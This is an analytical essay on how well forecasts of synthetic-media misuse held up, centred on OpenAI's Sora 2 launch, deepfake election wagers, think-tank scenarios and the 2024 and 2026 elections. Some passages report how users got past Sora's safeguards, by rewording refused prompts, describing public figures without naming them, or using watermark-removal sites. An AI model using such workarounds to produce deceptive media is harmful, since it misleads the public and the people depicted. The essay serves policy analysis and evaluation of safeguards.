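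When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it dropped an obligation that could have produced better forecasts of media misuse but had not yet done so for video. Its system card for the first Sora, published while it still tracked persuasion, gave no persuasion risk level and no probability. The persuasion category also never covered most sexual abuse.

### The launch documents for Sora 2

Sora 2 came out on 30 September 2025 with synchronised sound and a free iPhone app resembling TikTok. In the system card, OpenAI named the use of people's likenesses without consent and misleading videos as the new risks. It also warned of violent, sexual, terrorist and self-harm content, and prohibited fraud and the exploitation of minors.

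Sora's main safeguard was to block videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called "cameo". To create a cameo, users filmed themselves from several angles and recorded their voice. They could then let everyone use their likeness, restrict it to friends or keep it to themselves. They could also see every video made with it, including other people's drafts. OpenAI also wrote that Sora would not generate videos of public figures from text.

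The second safeguard helped viewers recognise the output. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), every video had a visible watermark at launch. In downloaded videos the watermark moved around the picture, which made it harder to crop out. The files also contained metadata recording their origin, and OpenAI kept search tools that could trace a video back to Sora.

The card does not discuss dead public figures. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had told the magazine PCMag that the app allowed "historical figures". Someone who read that Sora would not generate "public figures" would reasonably have expected that to rule out John F. Kennedy.

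The card also does not mention copyrighted characters, such as those in cartoons and video games. The launch post discusses copyright only for music and takedown requests. This is a step back from the first Sora, whose card described a ban on content that infringed intellectual property and a filter for identifying other people's material.

OpenAI had thought about copyright, however. Before the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was telling studios and agencies to opt out if they wanted to keep their work out of Sora (cited in Ha, 2025, *Sam Altman says Sora will add ‘granular,’ opt-in copyright controls*). The company told the broadcaster NPR that it knew about the copyrighted material and allowed it in order to give users more freedom (NPR, 2025, *Kiss reality goodbye*). OpenAI therefore foresaw the use of copyrighted characters and chose to permit it, but failed to disclose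 it as a risk in the card.

### The first month

Although people needed an invitation to use the app, it reached a million downloads in five days. OpenAI changed its rules repeatedly over the following weeks:

| Date | Change | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | Promises owners of characters control similar to an opt-in | 3 |
| 8 October | Says estates of "recently deceased" public figures can ask to exclude them from cameos | 8 |
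| 16 October | Announces a block on videos of Martin Luther King Jr. | 16 |
| 20 October | Promises performers and other individuals a say over any simulation of them | 20 |
| 30 October | Has temporarily dropped the invitation requirement in four countries | 30 |

Copyrighted characters caused the first dispute. Within hours, people were making videos of SpongeBob SquarePants as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal, according to 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the 3 October change in a blog post, which Cartoon Brew reprinted. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed the matter at length before launch but could now "do more than just theorize". Disney had meanwhile rejected the app, according to Reuters' *OpenAI unveils copyright controls as Disney rejects Sora app* (2025). 404 Media reported in *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*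 that, by 8 October, users were complaining that the new filters blocked almost everything they tried.

Next came complaints about fake videos of dead celebrities. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, begged people to stop sending her fake videos of him. Kelly Carlin-McCall, the daughter of the comedian George Carlin, was getting emails about such videos every day. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) describes both complaints and notes that OpenAI did not define "recently deceased". The OECD's incident monitor covers both families in one entry, *Families Condemn OpenAI Sora for AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Deceased Celebrities* (2025).

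King had been dead for 57 years, so an exception for the recently deceased would hardly have helped his family. Users had made videos of him stealing from a grocery store and acting out racial stereotypes. OpenAI blocked videos of him after his estate complained, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). The company said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but accepted that families should ultimately control how others used these figures' likenesses. But No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints* pointed out that users could still generate Elvis Presley and Tupac Shakur.

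The announcement of 20 October followed pressure from talent agencies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which the actor Bryan Cranston had alerted to possible abuses. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) reports that OpenAI promised performers and other individuals the right to decide whether and how people could simulate them. OpenAI had made much the same promise to living people at launch. The union and the agencies thanked the company for listening and joined it in supporting the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas.

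### False news and missing watermarks

About a week after launch, at least half a dozen websites offered to remove Sora's watermark. 404 Media tried three, and all of them worked in seconds. Hany Farid, the Berkeley specialist whose team had tested Stable Diffusion, called this "predictable", since people had done the same within hours of earlier releases. In the Sora 2 card, OpenAI had said only that no single measure could show where a video came from. Using the base rate for earlier watermarks, it could have forecast with confidence that Sora's would last a few days at most.

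False news was another named risk. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested the app for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They asked Sora for videos of 20 recent false claims, rewording any refused request up to twice. Sora produced 16 of the videos (80 percent), 11 of them on the first attempt. They included a Moldovan election official destroying ballots and a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing a boycott of the Super Bowl. The test left out claims about named public officials, whom Sora was supposed to block, so the 80 percent figure does not cover such claims.

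The test shows what a determined user could get from Sora, but not how often people tried or whether anyone believed the results. Rubinson and Chomnalez also found three Sora videos that people had shared as proof that police had pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters. The videos received millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many viewers appeared to think they were real.

OpenAI had described almost exactly this case for the first Sora, an invented protest passed off as news. All three videos still had the Sora watermark when they spread. Most of the criticism had been about how easily the mark could be removed, yet these fakes succeeded with it in place. Many people don't notice the watermark or don't know what it means, and a forecast that considered only how long it would survive would have missed this more basic problem.

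Software was no better at spotting fakes without a watermark. NewsGuard later removed the watermarks from Sora videos and showed them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which failed to recognise between 78 and 95 percent of them as AI-generated, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026). OpenAI's internal search tools could supposedly trace Sora videos with high accuracy, but journalists and worried viewers could not use them.

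Violent videos also got through, although OpenAI's filters had stopped about 95 percent of violent samples before launch. From mid-October, an account on X posted dozens of videos of women and girls being strangled, many of them described as teenagers, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled*. *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University, cites a civil rights group's finding that the lack of an explicit ban on "targeted hate" had helped racist, homophobic and misogynistic videos spread. OpenAI had tested its filters on hateful content, but the card's list of prohibited uses did not include hatred.

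### What became of Sora

OpenAI loosened some of the launch restrictions before it closed the app. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) said that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they declared that everyone pictured had consented. It described visible watermarks on "many" videos, no longer all, but said that videos made from such photographs would always carry one when shared.

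The declaration was a much weaker check than the cameo. People had to record themselves to create a cameo, but anyone with a photograph of a classmate could make the declaration by ticking a box. OpenAI promised especially strict filters when it relaxed the rule. The app closed about five weeks later, too soon to tell whether those filters were adequate.

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March, the day after publishing the new safety rules. Axios noted that downloads had fallen by 45 percent by January. Disney, which had rejected the app in October, had since agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the closure ended the deal before any money changed hands. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that the company also reversed its plans to put video generation into ChatGPT.

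Sora's website and app closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API, which let other companies build Sora into their own products. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company wants to bring Sora back. Nothing suggests that misuse was the main reason for the closure, so the closure doesn't confirm the warnings. It also didn't remove copies of Sora videos that people had already posted elsewhere.

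### Veo 3 and Seedance 2.0

In May 2025, four months before OpenAI released Sora 2, Google released Veo 3, which could make convincing video with sound. Google had said it would put an invisible watermark, SynthID, in the videos. After journalists at Time used Veo 3 to make realistic clips of riots and election fraud, the company said it would add a visible mark as well. OpenAI could therefore see before it launched Sora 2 that false news was an obvious use of such a model.

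Farid treated the two models as part of the same trend and expected both to intensify familiar kinds of abuse. He thought OpenAI was fairly good at safeguards but predicted that somebody else would eventually release a model without them, though he gave no date. In February 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, and within days a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt had spread widely. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, accused ByteDance of infringing copyright on a massive scale, and the company promised stronger safeguards.

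That partly fulfilled Farid's prediction, because ByteDance had some protections. It had already suspended a feature that could generate a person's voice from a photograph of their face. But the February 2026 dispute over celebrities and characters closely resembled Sora 2's first week the previous October, and anyone who remembered that week could have predicted it.

### How the Sora 2 warnings scored

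| Point | What OpenAI wrote before or at launch | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Misuse of likeness, misleading video, violent and sexual content | False news, violent clips, videos of the dead, copied characters | Partly right, with two large omissions |
| Who does it | No particular group | Mostly people making jokes or seeking attention, as far as the coverage shows | No forecast |
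| Tool | Sora 2 itself | Sora 2, with other sites used to strip watermarks and spread videos | Right |
| Scale | No number | A million downloads in five days and millions of views for a few fakes | No forecast |
| When | No date | From the first hours | No forecast |

OpenAI predicted which tool people would misuse better than the developers of image and voice models had, but largely because it ran the app on which people made the videos. It was worse at predicting the kind of harm. Its 2022 document on DALL·E 2 had covered most of the later abuse under some heading, but the Sora 2 card had no heading for copyrighted characters, the subject of the largest dispute in the first week.

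Dead public figures are harder to classify. "Misuse of likeness" could include them, but the card linked that risk to consent, which a dead person cannot give through a cameo. OpenAI evidently considered historical figures, since it had a policy on them. It may not have expected that users would depict people whose children were still alive and could object, or that so many of the videos would be degrading. It seems fair to count this as a miss, because within days the company restricted something it had treated as free expression.

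OpenAI named false news, violence and the weakness of watermarks as risks but underestimated them. It didn't say how common they would be, so the evidence of underestimation comes from what it did afterwards. If OpenAI had expected people to evade its block on public figures by describing them, it would have tested for that. On 10 October, Rubinson and Chomnalez got a lookalike of Ukraine's president by asking for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same request failed on 15 and 16 October, so OpenAI had probably blocked it by then. Other people were describing Hitler's hair and moustache instead of using his name.

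Fraud and sexual deepfakes of real people were not prominent in coverage of Sora 2's first weeks, although OpenAI had named both as risks. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, showed reporters a Sora video of a child begging its parents for bail money, but this was a demonstration, not an actual scam. Neither harm was necessarily rare, because public records miss many cases of both. Consent checks probably reduced sexual abuse on Sora, if only because other tools were easier to use for it.

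Deceptive election videos are a similar case. OpenAI had built a filter for them in 2024, but Sora 2 still produced false ballot videos in NewsGuard's test. The United States held no national election while the app was open, so a low number of recorded cases from that period would be weak evidence about the effect Sora would have had in a presidential election year.

Solomon Messing, a political scientist at NYU, told NPR that researchers had panicked about deepfakes a couple of years earlier, but few of the videos had gained much attention and society had not decayed. The pepper-spray videos show that a Sora fake could reach millions of people, but nobody has shown that they changed viewers' opinions of the police or their votes.

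### Whether quick correction is enough

OpenAI's defenders can reply that this is how staged release should work. The company opened the app by invitation, said that its safeguards might change and corrected several problems within three weeks. It could not have predicted in September exactly which videos people would make, and it learned more about that from a few days of public use than it could have from months of internal discussion. It could also still change the service's rules, whereas it could have done nothing about the videos of King if it had released Sora 2 as an open-weight model.

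The argument is convincing for abuse that was hard to anticipate, such as the particular phrase that produced a lookalike of Ukraine's president. It is much weaker for copyrighted characters. OpenAI knew that users could make them and had told studios to opt out, so it did not need a public release to discover the problem. It did learn from the release how strongly the owners would object.

A staged release also limits harm only if it limits who sees the output. Invitations restricted who could make a Sora video, but anybody on TikTok or X could see one. People sent Zelda Williams fake videos of her father, and she did not need a Sora account to receive them. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 with a small group, only the user and the company saw most of the bad output. Sora was built for sharing, so people outside the test group suffered much of the damage and had to report it.

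How quickly the developer responded depended on who complained. Large studios got a new policy in three days, and King's estate got a block in sixteen days. Families of less famous people had to request removal, and could do so only if their relative had died recently enough. Women who objected to strangulation videos had no estate or trade association to negotiate for them. A developer that relies on complaints will probably correct harms to organised groups first, so it is more important to forecast harms to people who aren't organised.

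OpenAI could have made the invitation stage a better test by publishing, before each expansion, what misuse it expected and how much would make it stop expanding. It dropped the invitation requirement a month after launch without reporting how many videos it had blocked or removed. Outsiders could see that the rules had changed but could not tell whether abuse had fallen before the app opened to more people.

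## Threat assessments, rankings and bets by outsiders

Academics, think tanks and governments also forecast how people will misuse synthetic media. They usually know less than a developer about the next model, but they can compare all the tools on the market and have no stake in a launch. In 2018 a few researchers bet drinks on a forecast.

### The 2018 wager

The word "deepfake" dates from December 2017, when somebody using that name online put celebrities' faces onto performers in pornographic videos. By June 2018, Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, was betting that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign anywhere in the world by the end of the year. For her to win, the video had to get more than two million views before anyone debunked it, according to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections?* (2018), which quotes Wired.

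Climateer Investing's *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), which reproduces much of IEEE Spectrum's report, gives the stakes as Manhattan cocktails for the "yes" camp and tiki drinks for the "no" camp. Tim Hwang, who directed a Harvard and MIT programme on the ethics of AI, was among the doubters. He thought plenty of people had a financial interest in using the technology, and wondered why nobody had done so yet.

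The doubters won the wager. In December 2018, Hwang wrote in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* that deepfakes had not appeared in the American midterm elections, and bet that they would not matter in 2020 either. A doctored video did cause a row around the midterms, but it was an ordinary clip of the journalist Jim Acosta that somebody had sped up (InformationWeek, *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election*). The wager covered the whole world, and evidence from outside the United States also supports the doubters. In November 2019, Matt Price of the security company ZeroFox still knew of no genuinely malicious deepfake in circulation (Meneses, 2021, *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*).

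Crootof's bet specified the kind of harm, the tool, the scale and the deadline. Forecasts this precise are rare because they can clearly be proved wrong. Hany Farid, a specialist in fake images, came fairly close to this precision in July 2018, when he told the Associated Press that he expected deepfakes in the midterms and in the 2020 election (quoted by beSpacific), but he didn't specify the scale. By August 2024 he was more careful. He wrote in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024) that such misinformation would "definitely" affect the election but that nobody knew how much, a forecast that a single changed vote would make correct.

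Even the wager's terms could have caused an argument. In 2019 somebody slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, to make her sound drunk. One tweet of it had more than 6.3 million views by the end of July, according to Biometric Update's *Harmful application of deepfakes growing rapidly online, new report warns*. The video did the kind of damage Crootof had in mind, but it would have failed her test because it was made without AI.

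The opposite problem arose in 2025, when a deepfake of the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, announcing invented transport rules passed two million views. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) gives that total but not how many views the video had before AFP's fact-checkers exposed it. The outcome of a bet on the same terms for 2025 would have depended on that missing number.

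### Hwang's argument from the attacker's costs

Hwang set out his reasoning in two papers in 2020. In the first, *Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020), written for a NATO research centre, he asked what a propagandist would gain from a deepfake compared with the alternatives. Making a good one took suitable footage, programming skill and processors that cost a few thousand dollars each, and researchers had used up to eight of them. Crude fakes, known as "cheapfakes", cost almost nothing and worked well. They could be made by slowing down a real video or putting a false caption on an old photograph.

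In his second paper, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, Hwang added that attackers need to avoid being traced. According to ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact*, he told reporters that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had interfered in the 2016 election, achieved a lot with cheap labour and would gain little from small AI projects.

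His short-term forecast was right. CSET quotes a VentureBeat article from the end of the 2020 campaign that described the role of deepfakes as "little more than a cameo". He was also right that the tools would become apps anyone could use.

Two of his longer-term expectations have done badly. He thought detection software would largely contain common deepfakes, because a popular tool produces many samples for training a detector. This makes sense for a few face-swapping programs that change slowly, but developers now release new generators every few months. There was reason for doubt even in 2020, as Meneses notes that the winner of a detection contest run by Facebook missed more than a third of the deepfakes in the test. Six years later, most of the chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had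 made the material themselves (Ahmed, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, 2026). Specialist detectors may do better, but an ordinary viewer is likely to ask a chatbot.

Hwang also expected the most serious danger to come from well-funded groups that would build their own models and hold a fake back until a critical moment. No known case fits this. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the fake Biden call of 2024 for a dollar. States have used AI for propaganda, but with ordinary products. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world, some of which published them. This case is closer to another of Hwang's warnings, that a fixation on deepfakes would distract people from AI-generated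 false identities.

Hwang's weakest assumption was that attackers' costs would stay high. He wrote that a shortage of recordings would limit whom attackers could imitate, and that deepfakes would need human scriptwriters "for the foreseeable future". Less than three years later, Microsoft's VALL-E could copy a voice from three seconds of speech, and language models could write the script. Hwang did say that the balance of costs and benefits would change, but gave no date. Anyone who bases a forecast on an attacker's costs should state how far those costs would have to change to reverse it.

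### Did the warnings prevent a deepfake election in 2020?

Meneses offers a different explanation for the quiet election of 2020. Politicians and researchers had warned about deepfakes for two years. Marco Rubio, then a senator, said that an enemy once needed aircraft carriers to threaten the United States and now needed only a very realistic fake video. Meneses argues that the warnings were exaggerated but worked, because they led social networks to ban deceptive deepfakes, California and Texas to pass laws, and the public to become warier. He also credits the difficulty of making a good deepfake, which had little to do with the warnings.

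This would make the forecast for 2020 self-defeating, but the evidence is thin. Nobody has shown that the bans and laws stopped a particular video. In the week before the vote, starting on 27 October, and the days after it, Twitter put warning labels on 300,000 election tweets, but its summary of this work did not mention deepfakes. Meneses points out that platforms may have blocked some deepfakes before anyone saw them, which would leave no public record.

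Hwang's explanation has the advantage that he stated it in advance, as did the security company Nisos, which wrote a year before the vote that it did not expect deepfakes to be widely used in disinformation campaigns, including in the 2020 election. If warnings and new rules had been decisive, deepfakes should have become common where there were few of either, whereas if cheapfakes were simply good enough, they should have dominated everywhere. Counts from Bangladesh in 2024, when cheapfakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to one, fit the cheapfake explanation better.

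### Bateman's ten financial scenarios

In July 2020 Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, applied the same kind of reasoning to financial crime. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman 2020) describes ten schemes. For each, he started with an existing crime, asked how synthetic media might make it more effective, and judged, without giving probabilities, whether criminals would bother to use it. More than thirty experts had discussed the subject with Carnegie that February but disagreed sharply, so the judgements are his own.

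He divided the schemes by audience. "Narrowcast" fakes go to one person through a private channel such as a phone call, while "broadcast" fakes go to the public. He thought narrowcast fakes had received too little attention.

Two of the crimes had already begun when Bateman wrote. Indian authorities had received reports of deepfake extortion in April 2020, and in 2019 fraudsters had used a cloned voice to persuade the head of a British firm to send them $243,000. *Warning*, a later paper on whether people can recognise cloned speech, describes a second payment fraud. In 2020, a bank manager in Hong Kong transferred $400,000 after a call from someone who sounded like a company director. Bateman suggested that a more ambitious fraudster could use a deepfake in a live video call. Attackers later stole $25 million this way, according to Professional Security's *AI safety report*.

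Judy Skene, an 86-year-old Canadian, lost more than $900,000 in a cryptocurrency impostor scam that used a fake Mark Carney. She told her story to CTV News in 2026, according to *The Deepfake Watchlist* (Zohaib Ahmed, 2026), a bulletin from a company that sells deepfake detection.

| Scenario | Best documented case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity theft | Reporter enters his own bank account with a cloned voice, 2023 | Demonstrated |
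| 2. Impostor scam | Fake Carney investment scheme, from 2025 | Occurred |
| 3. Extortion with synthetic pornography | Reports to Indian authorities, 2020 | Already occurring |
| 4. Payment fraud | $25 million stolen through a video call | Occurred, after smaller cases in 2019 and 2020 |
| 5. Share manipulation with a fabricated event | None with a confirmed effect on a share price | Not established |
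| 6. Share manipulation with AI-run accounts | None confirmed | Not established |
| 7. Bank run started by AI-run accounts | None confirmed | Not established |
| 8. Flash crash | Fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, 2023 | Partly: a brief dip, with no sign of a financial motive |
| 9. Fabricated government action | Fake Carney transport rules, 2025 | Partly: not a financial rule |
| 10. Fake public comments on financial rules | None confirmed | Not established |

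Of the first four scenarios, which are the narrowcast ones, three have happened and the fourth has been shown to be possible. None of the six broadcast scenarios has fully come about. These results support Bateman, who said that deepfakes did not threaten the stability of healthy financial markets and urged banks to pay more attention to private calls. The empty rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because an effective network of fake accounts may never be identified.

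He also expected cloned-voice family scams to stay rarer than indiscriminate scams because each took so much work. The FBI's small total for "distress" scams in 2025 is consistent with that, although it omits many victims. Like Hwang, however, he based his forecast on practical difficulties that have since eased. He described the criminal controlling the cloned voice by typing during the call and called automating the conversation "a complex and novel undertaking", but companies now sell that capability by the minute.

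### Ranking AI crimes in a workshop

In February 2019, researchers at University College London invited 31 people to a two-day workshop on future crime. Fourteen were academics, ten came from government, defence and the police, and seven from the private sector. Small mixed groups rated about twenty crimes that AI might make possible over the next fifteen years.

They rated each crime on four scales: the harm it would do, the criminal's gain, how achievable it was, and how hard it would be to stop. For each scale, a group placed notes on a grid of sixteen squares, in columns of one, two, three, four, three, two and one. The shape forces people to pick out the extremes and saves them from arguing about the middle. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores and put the four scales on a common footing. They then combined them:

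severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping it) and (harm + gain)

A crime had to be both feasible and damaging to rank highly. Fake audio and video of real people ranked first overall and scored high on all four scales, though lower on the criminal's gain than on the other three. The examples included impostors calling elderly parents while posing as their children, phone calls requesting access to secure systems under false pretences, and fake videos of public figures. All three have since happened in some form, so the forecast was a good one. It came four years before anyone could buy convincing voice cloning cheaply.

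The second of the top six was the use of driverless cars as weapons, which has no comparable record of cases. The workshop looked ahead to 2034, so it is too early to call this a false alarm. The top six also included AI-written fake news.

The list had no category for sexual images made without consent, although pornography already made up nearly all deepfake videos online. The scoring method would probably have ranked one low anyway. Delegates gave stalking a low harm score because it targets one person at a time and, in their view, could not operate at scale. Under the formula above, a low harm score limits the total however easy the crime is. For example, a crime that scores 1.5 for achievability and 1.5 for difficulty of stopping it, but −1 for harm and −0.5 for gain, has a severity of −1.5, the smaller of the two pairs' sums (3 and −1.5). The Grok episode showed that a crime can target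 people one at a time and still harm a very large number of them.

The organisers acknowledged that current events, including anxiety about election interference, had shaped the ratings. A group of police, officials and technologists may also be slower to think of abuse that mostly affects women and girls, and any crime the group did not list could not be ranked.

### The British government's assessment to 2025

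The UK government's 2023 paper *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* combines intelligence assessments, research and expert opinion. Unlike most warnings, it includes a key that defines its terms as probabilities. "Likely" means 55 to 75 percent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent, and "almost certain" at least 95 percent. In principle, anyone can use these ranges to calculate a Brier score for its forecasts.

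Officials expected generative AI to amplify existing threats more than create new ones, and expected fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images to be among the most likely and most damaging risks. Events over the following two years fit both expectations. Officials also expected risks to political systems to become as significant as these digital crimes, but the 2024 elections offer much less support for that forecast.

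The scores are less informative than the key suggests. One forecast was that AI was highly likely to help criminals commit a range of crimes more often and more skilfully, from scams and ransomware to voice cloning and the making of child sexual abuse images. If "highly likely" is taken as 85 percent, the midpoint of its range, the Brier score is about 0.02 if the forecast is true and 0.72 if it is false. But the forecast covers eight crimes. If all eight had to accelerate for the forecast to be true, and they were independent, each would need a probability of about 98 percent to give 85 percent for the whole (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85).

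Even one of the eight is hard to settle. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation's reports of AI-generated abuse material rose, but its count of still images fell. The deadline is also vague, because "to 2025" could mean the start or end of that year, and another passage refers to the next 18 months.

Officials also called it almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge. This is a useful reminder for ministers but hardly a forecast, because something unexpected always happens. The officials wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, but "could" is not in their key of probability terms, so they gave no probability for this warning.

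### The elections of 2024

Elections are the best test of outsiders' forecasts because they have fixed dates and many people watch for fakes. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was amplifying that risk. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election", in which voters could be flooded with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud.

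Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a wave of political misinformation. They tested this in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. For every case in Wired's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024, they judged whether somebody meant to deceive and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

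They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice used a clone of it to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Someone could have made each of the other 39 items, which were deceptive, for no more than a few hundred dollars by hiring an actor, an impersonator or a photo editor. One supposed deepfake turned out to be a video of a hired actor. The analysis also cites the News Literacy Project's finding that cheapfakes appeared seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the American election.

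These findings call for caution, partly because Kapoor and Narayanan were assessing their own forecast and judged intent themselves. The database must also be incomplete, since a similar list from the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, although it covers a longer period. The cost comparison is also more convincing for a single fake than for a thousand. A campaign can easily afford to pay an actor $300 for one clip instead of $1 for an AI version, but a thousand clips would cost $300,000 with actors and $1,000 with AI.

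Kapoor and Narayanan argue that making false content was never the hard part of propaganda. Propagandists have to get people to look at it, and AI does little to make that cheaper. Carl Miller of the think tank Demos told the Columbia Journalism Review that influence operations mostly flatter people's existing beliefs, rather than changing minds with convincing fakes as outsiders imagine. An expert quoted by PolitiFact said the two biggest false stories of the last weeks of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread without much help from AI. Another researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes had still been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

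### Why the videos were less persuasive than people feared

Political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger had evidence from 2020 on how deceptive political deepfake videos are. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes their two experiments with 5,724 Americans.

In the first experiment, people scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, in the form of a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a sketch by an impersonator. Other feeds had an ordinary attack advertisement or nothing extra. The video and the written story each deceived 42 percent of the people who saw them, and the audio clip deceived 44 percent. The video lowered people's opinion of Warren slightly, but by no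 more than the attack advertisement did.

Most warnings compared a world with deepfakes to a world without them. The experiment compared a deepfake with the other lies a propagandist could tell, which is the comparison needed to assess marginal risk. About 42% of people believe the story whether they watch the video or read the text. The video therefore adds deception only if it reaches more people than the text would have.

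The second experiment mixed real and fake clips in a feed of eight and asked the same people to tell them apart. Only 21 percent recognised a fake in which Hillary Clinton made a dull point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent recognised one in which Donald Trump resigned before the election. This undermines the usual warning about a shocking video on the eve of the vote. In 2019 a newspaper asked readers to imagine the Democratic nominee endorsing Trump, but a fake that shocking would probably be among the easiest to doubt.

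The experiment tested only 2020-quality fakes of a scandal involving one politician. It showed every participant the material, so it could not measure whether people share video more than text. The findings also don't apply to fraud, because voters judge a scandal partly by party loyalty, while an employee who hears the boss's voice on the phone mainly wants to know whether it is really the boss. This may explain why the private deceptions Bateman described came true while the public ones mostly did not.

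### The 2026 midterms

AI was used more in the 2026 U.S. midterm elections than the elections of 2018, 2020 and 2024 would have led people to expect. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project considers the $137 million figure almost certainly too low.

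The increase is more than 2,700-fold, which exaggerates the change because the starting figure was so small. The sums are the value of the advertisements, about $620,000 each on average, and most of that presumably paid for showing them, which supports the argument that distribution is the expensive part. Campaigns with large advertising budgets could buy an audience for synthetic video, but an anonymous forger usually could not.

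Most warnings had been wrong about who would be responsible. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that the great majority of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns, which put Democratic opponents in invented scenes. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Republicans were also targets, including a candidate for governor shown embracing Hillary Clinton. Many viewers would have recognised such scenes as invented, but much of the material carried no notice that it was AI-generated.

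The forecast that synthetic media would become common in American campaigns came true eight years after Farid first gave a date for it. The forecast that it would change election results is still untested. Campaigns spent money on it because they thought it would work, but they have always paid for advertising of doubtful value. The 2020 experiment suggests that the synthetic advertisements may have been about as persuasive as the attack advertisements they replaced.

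Some voters now ask AI systems about candidates, and Xinhua describes groups on the left and the right that track the answers and advise campaigns on how to influence them. Almost none of the early warnings mentioned this development. Publishing accurate material for a chatbot to find is ordinary publicity, but planting false articles for it to repeat would be misuse, a new kind of disinformation that requires no deepfake.

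### Loss of trust

People who gave the early warnings can reply that counting fakes misses the main damage. If voters come to doubt every recording, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as AI. Researchers call this the liar's dividend, and it would not appear in a database of deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it is a real danger but left it out of their study. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon launched a coup partly because they thought a video of the president was fake, though Meneses notes that it was real.

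The 2020 experiments give this reply some support. Participants often rejected genuine clips that embarrassed their own party. Half of the Republicans but only 20 percent of the Democrats accepted real footage of Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president at a deal after his election. Eighty-one percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats accepted a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19. But partisans dismissed unwelcome news long before deepfakes existed, and the researchers had no measurement from that time to show that the habit had grown.

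Election results can't settle whether trust is declining, so a forecast of declining trust needs a separate test. Researchers could show the same genuine clips to similar groups every year and record how many people believe them.

A forecast that nobody will be able to trust what they see may also help to bring that about. In experiments with written news, official warnings about fake stories made people doubt true headlines as well. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* raises the possibility that alarm about AI and elections could lower trust in democracy and divert attention from other harms.

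### The missing scores

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask the public for probabilities and score them when a question resolves. They could supply scored probabilities, which nearly all of these assessments lack. But few questions on the misuse of synthetic media have resolved, and nobody appears to have published Brier scores for a set of them, either for the public or for expert panels. There is therefore no good evidence on whether crowds of forecasters predict media misuse better than think tanks or developers do.

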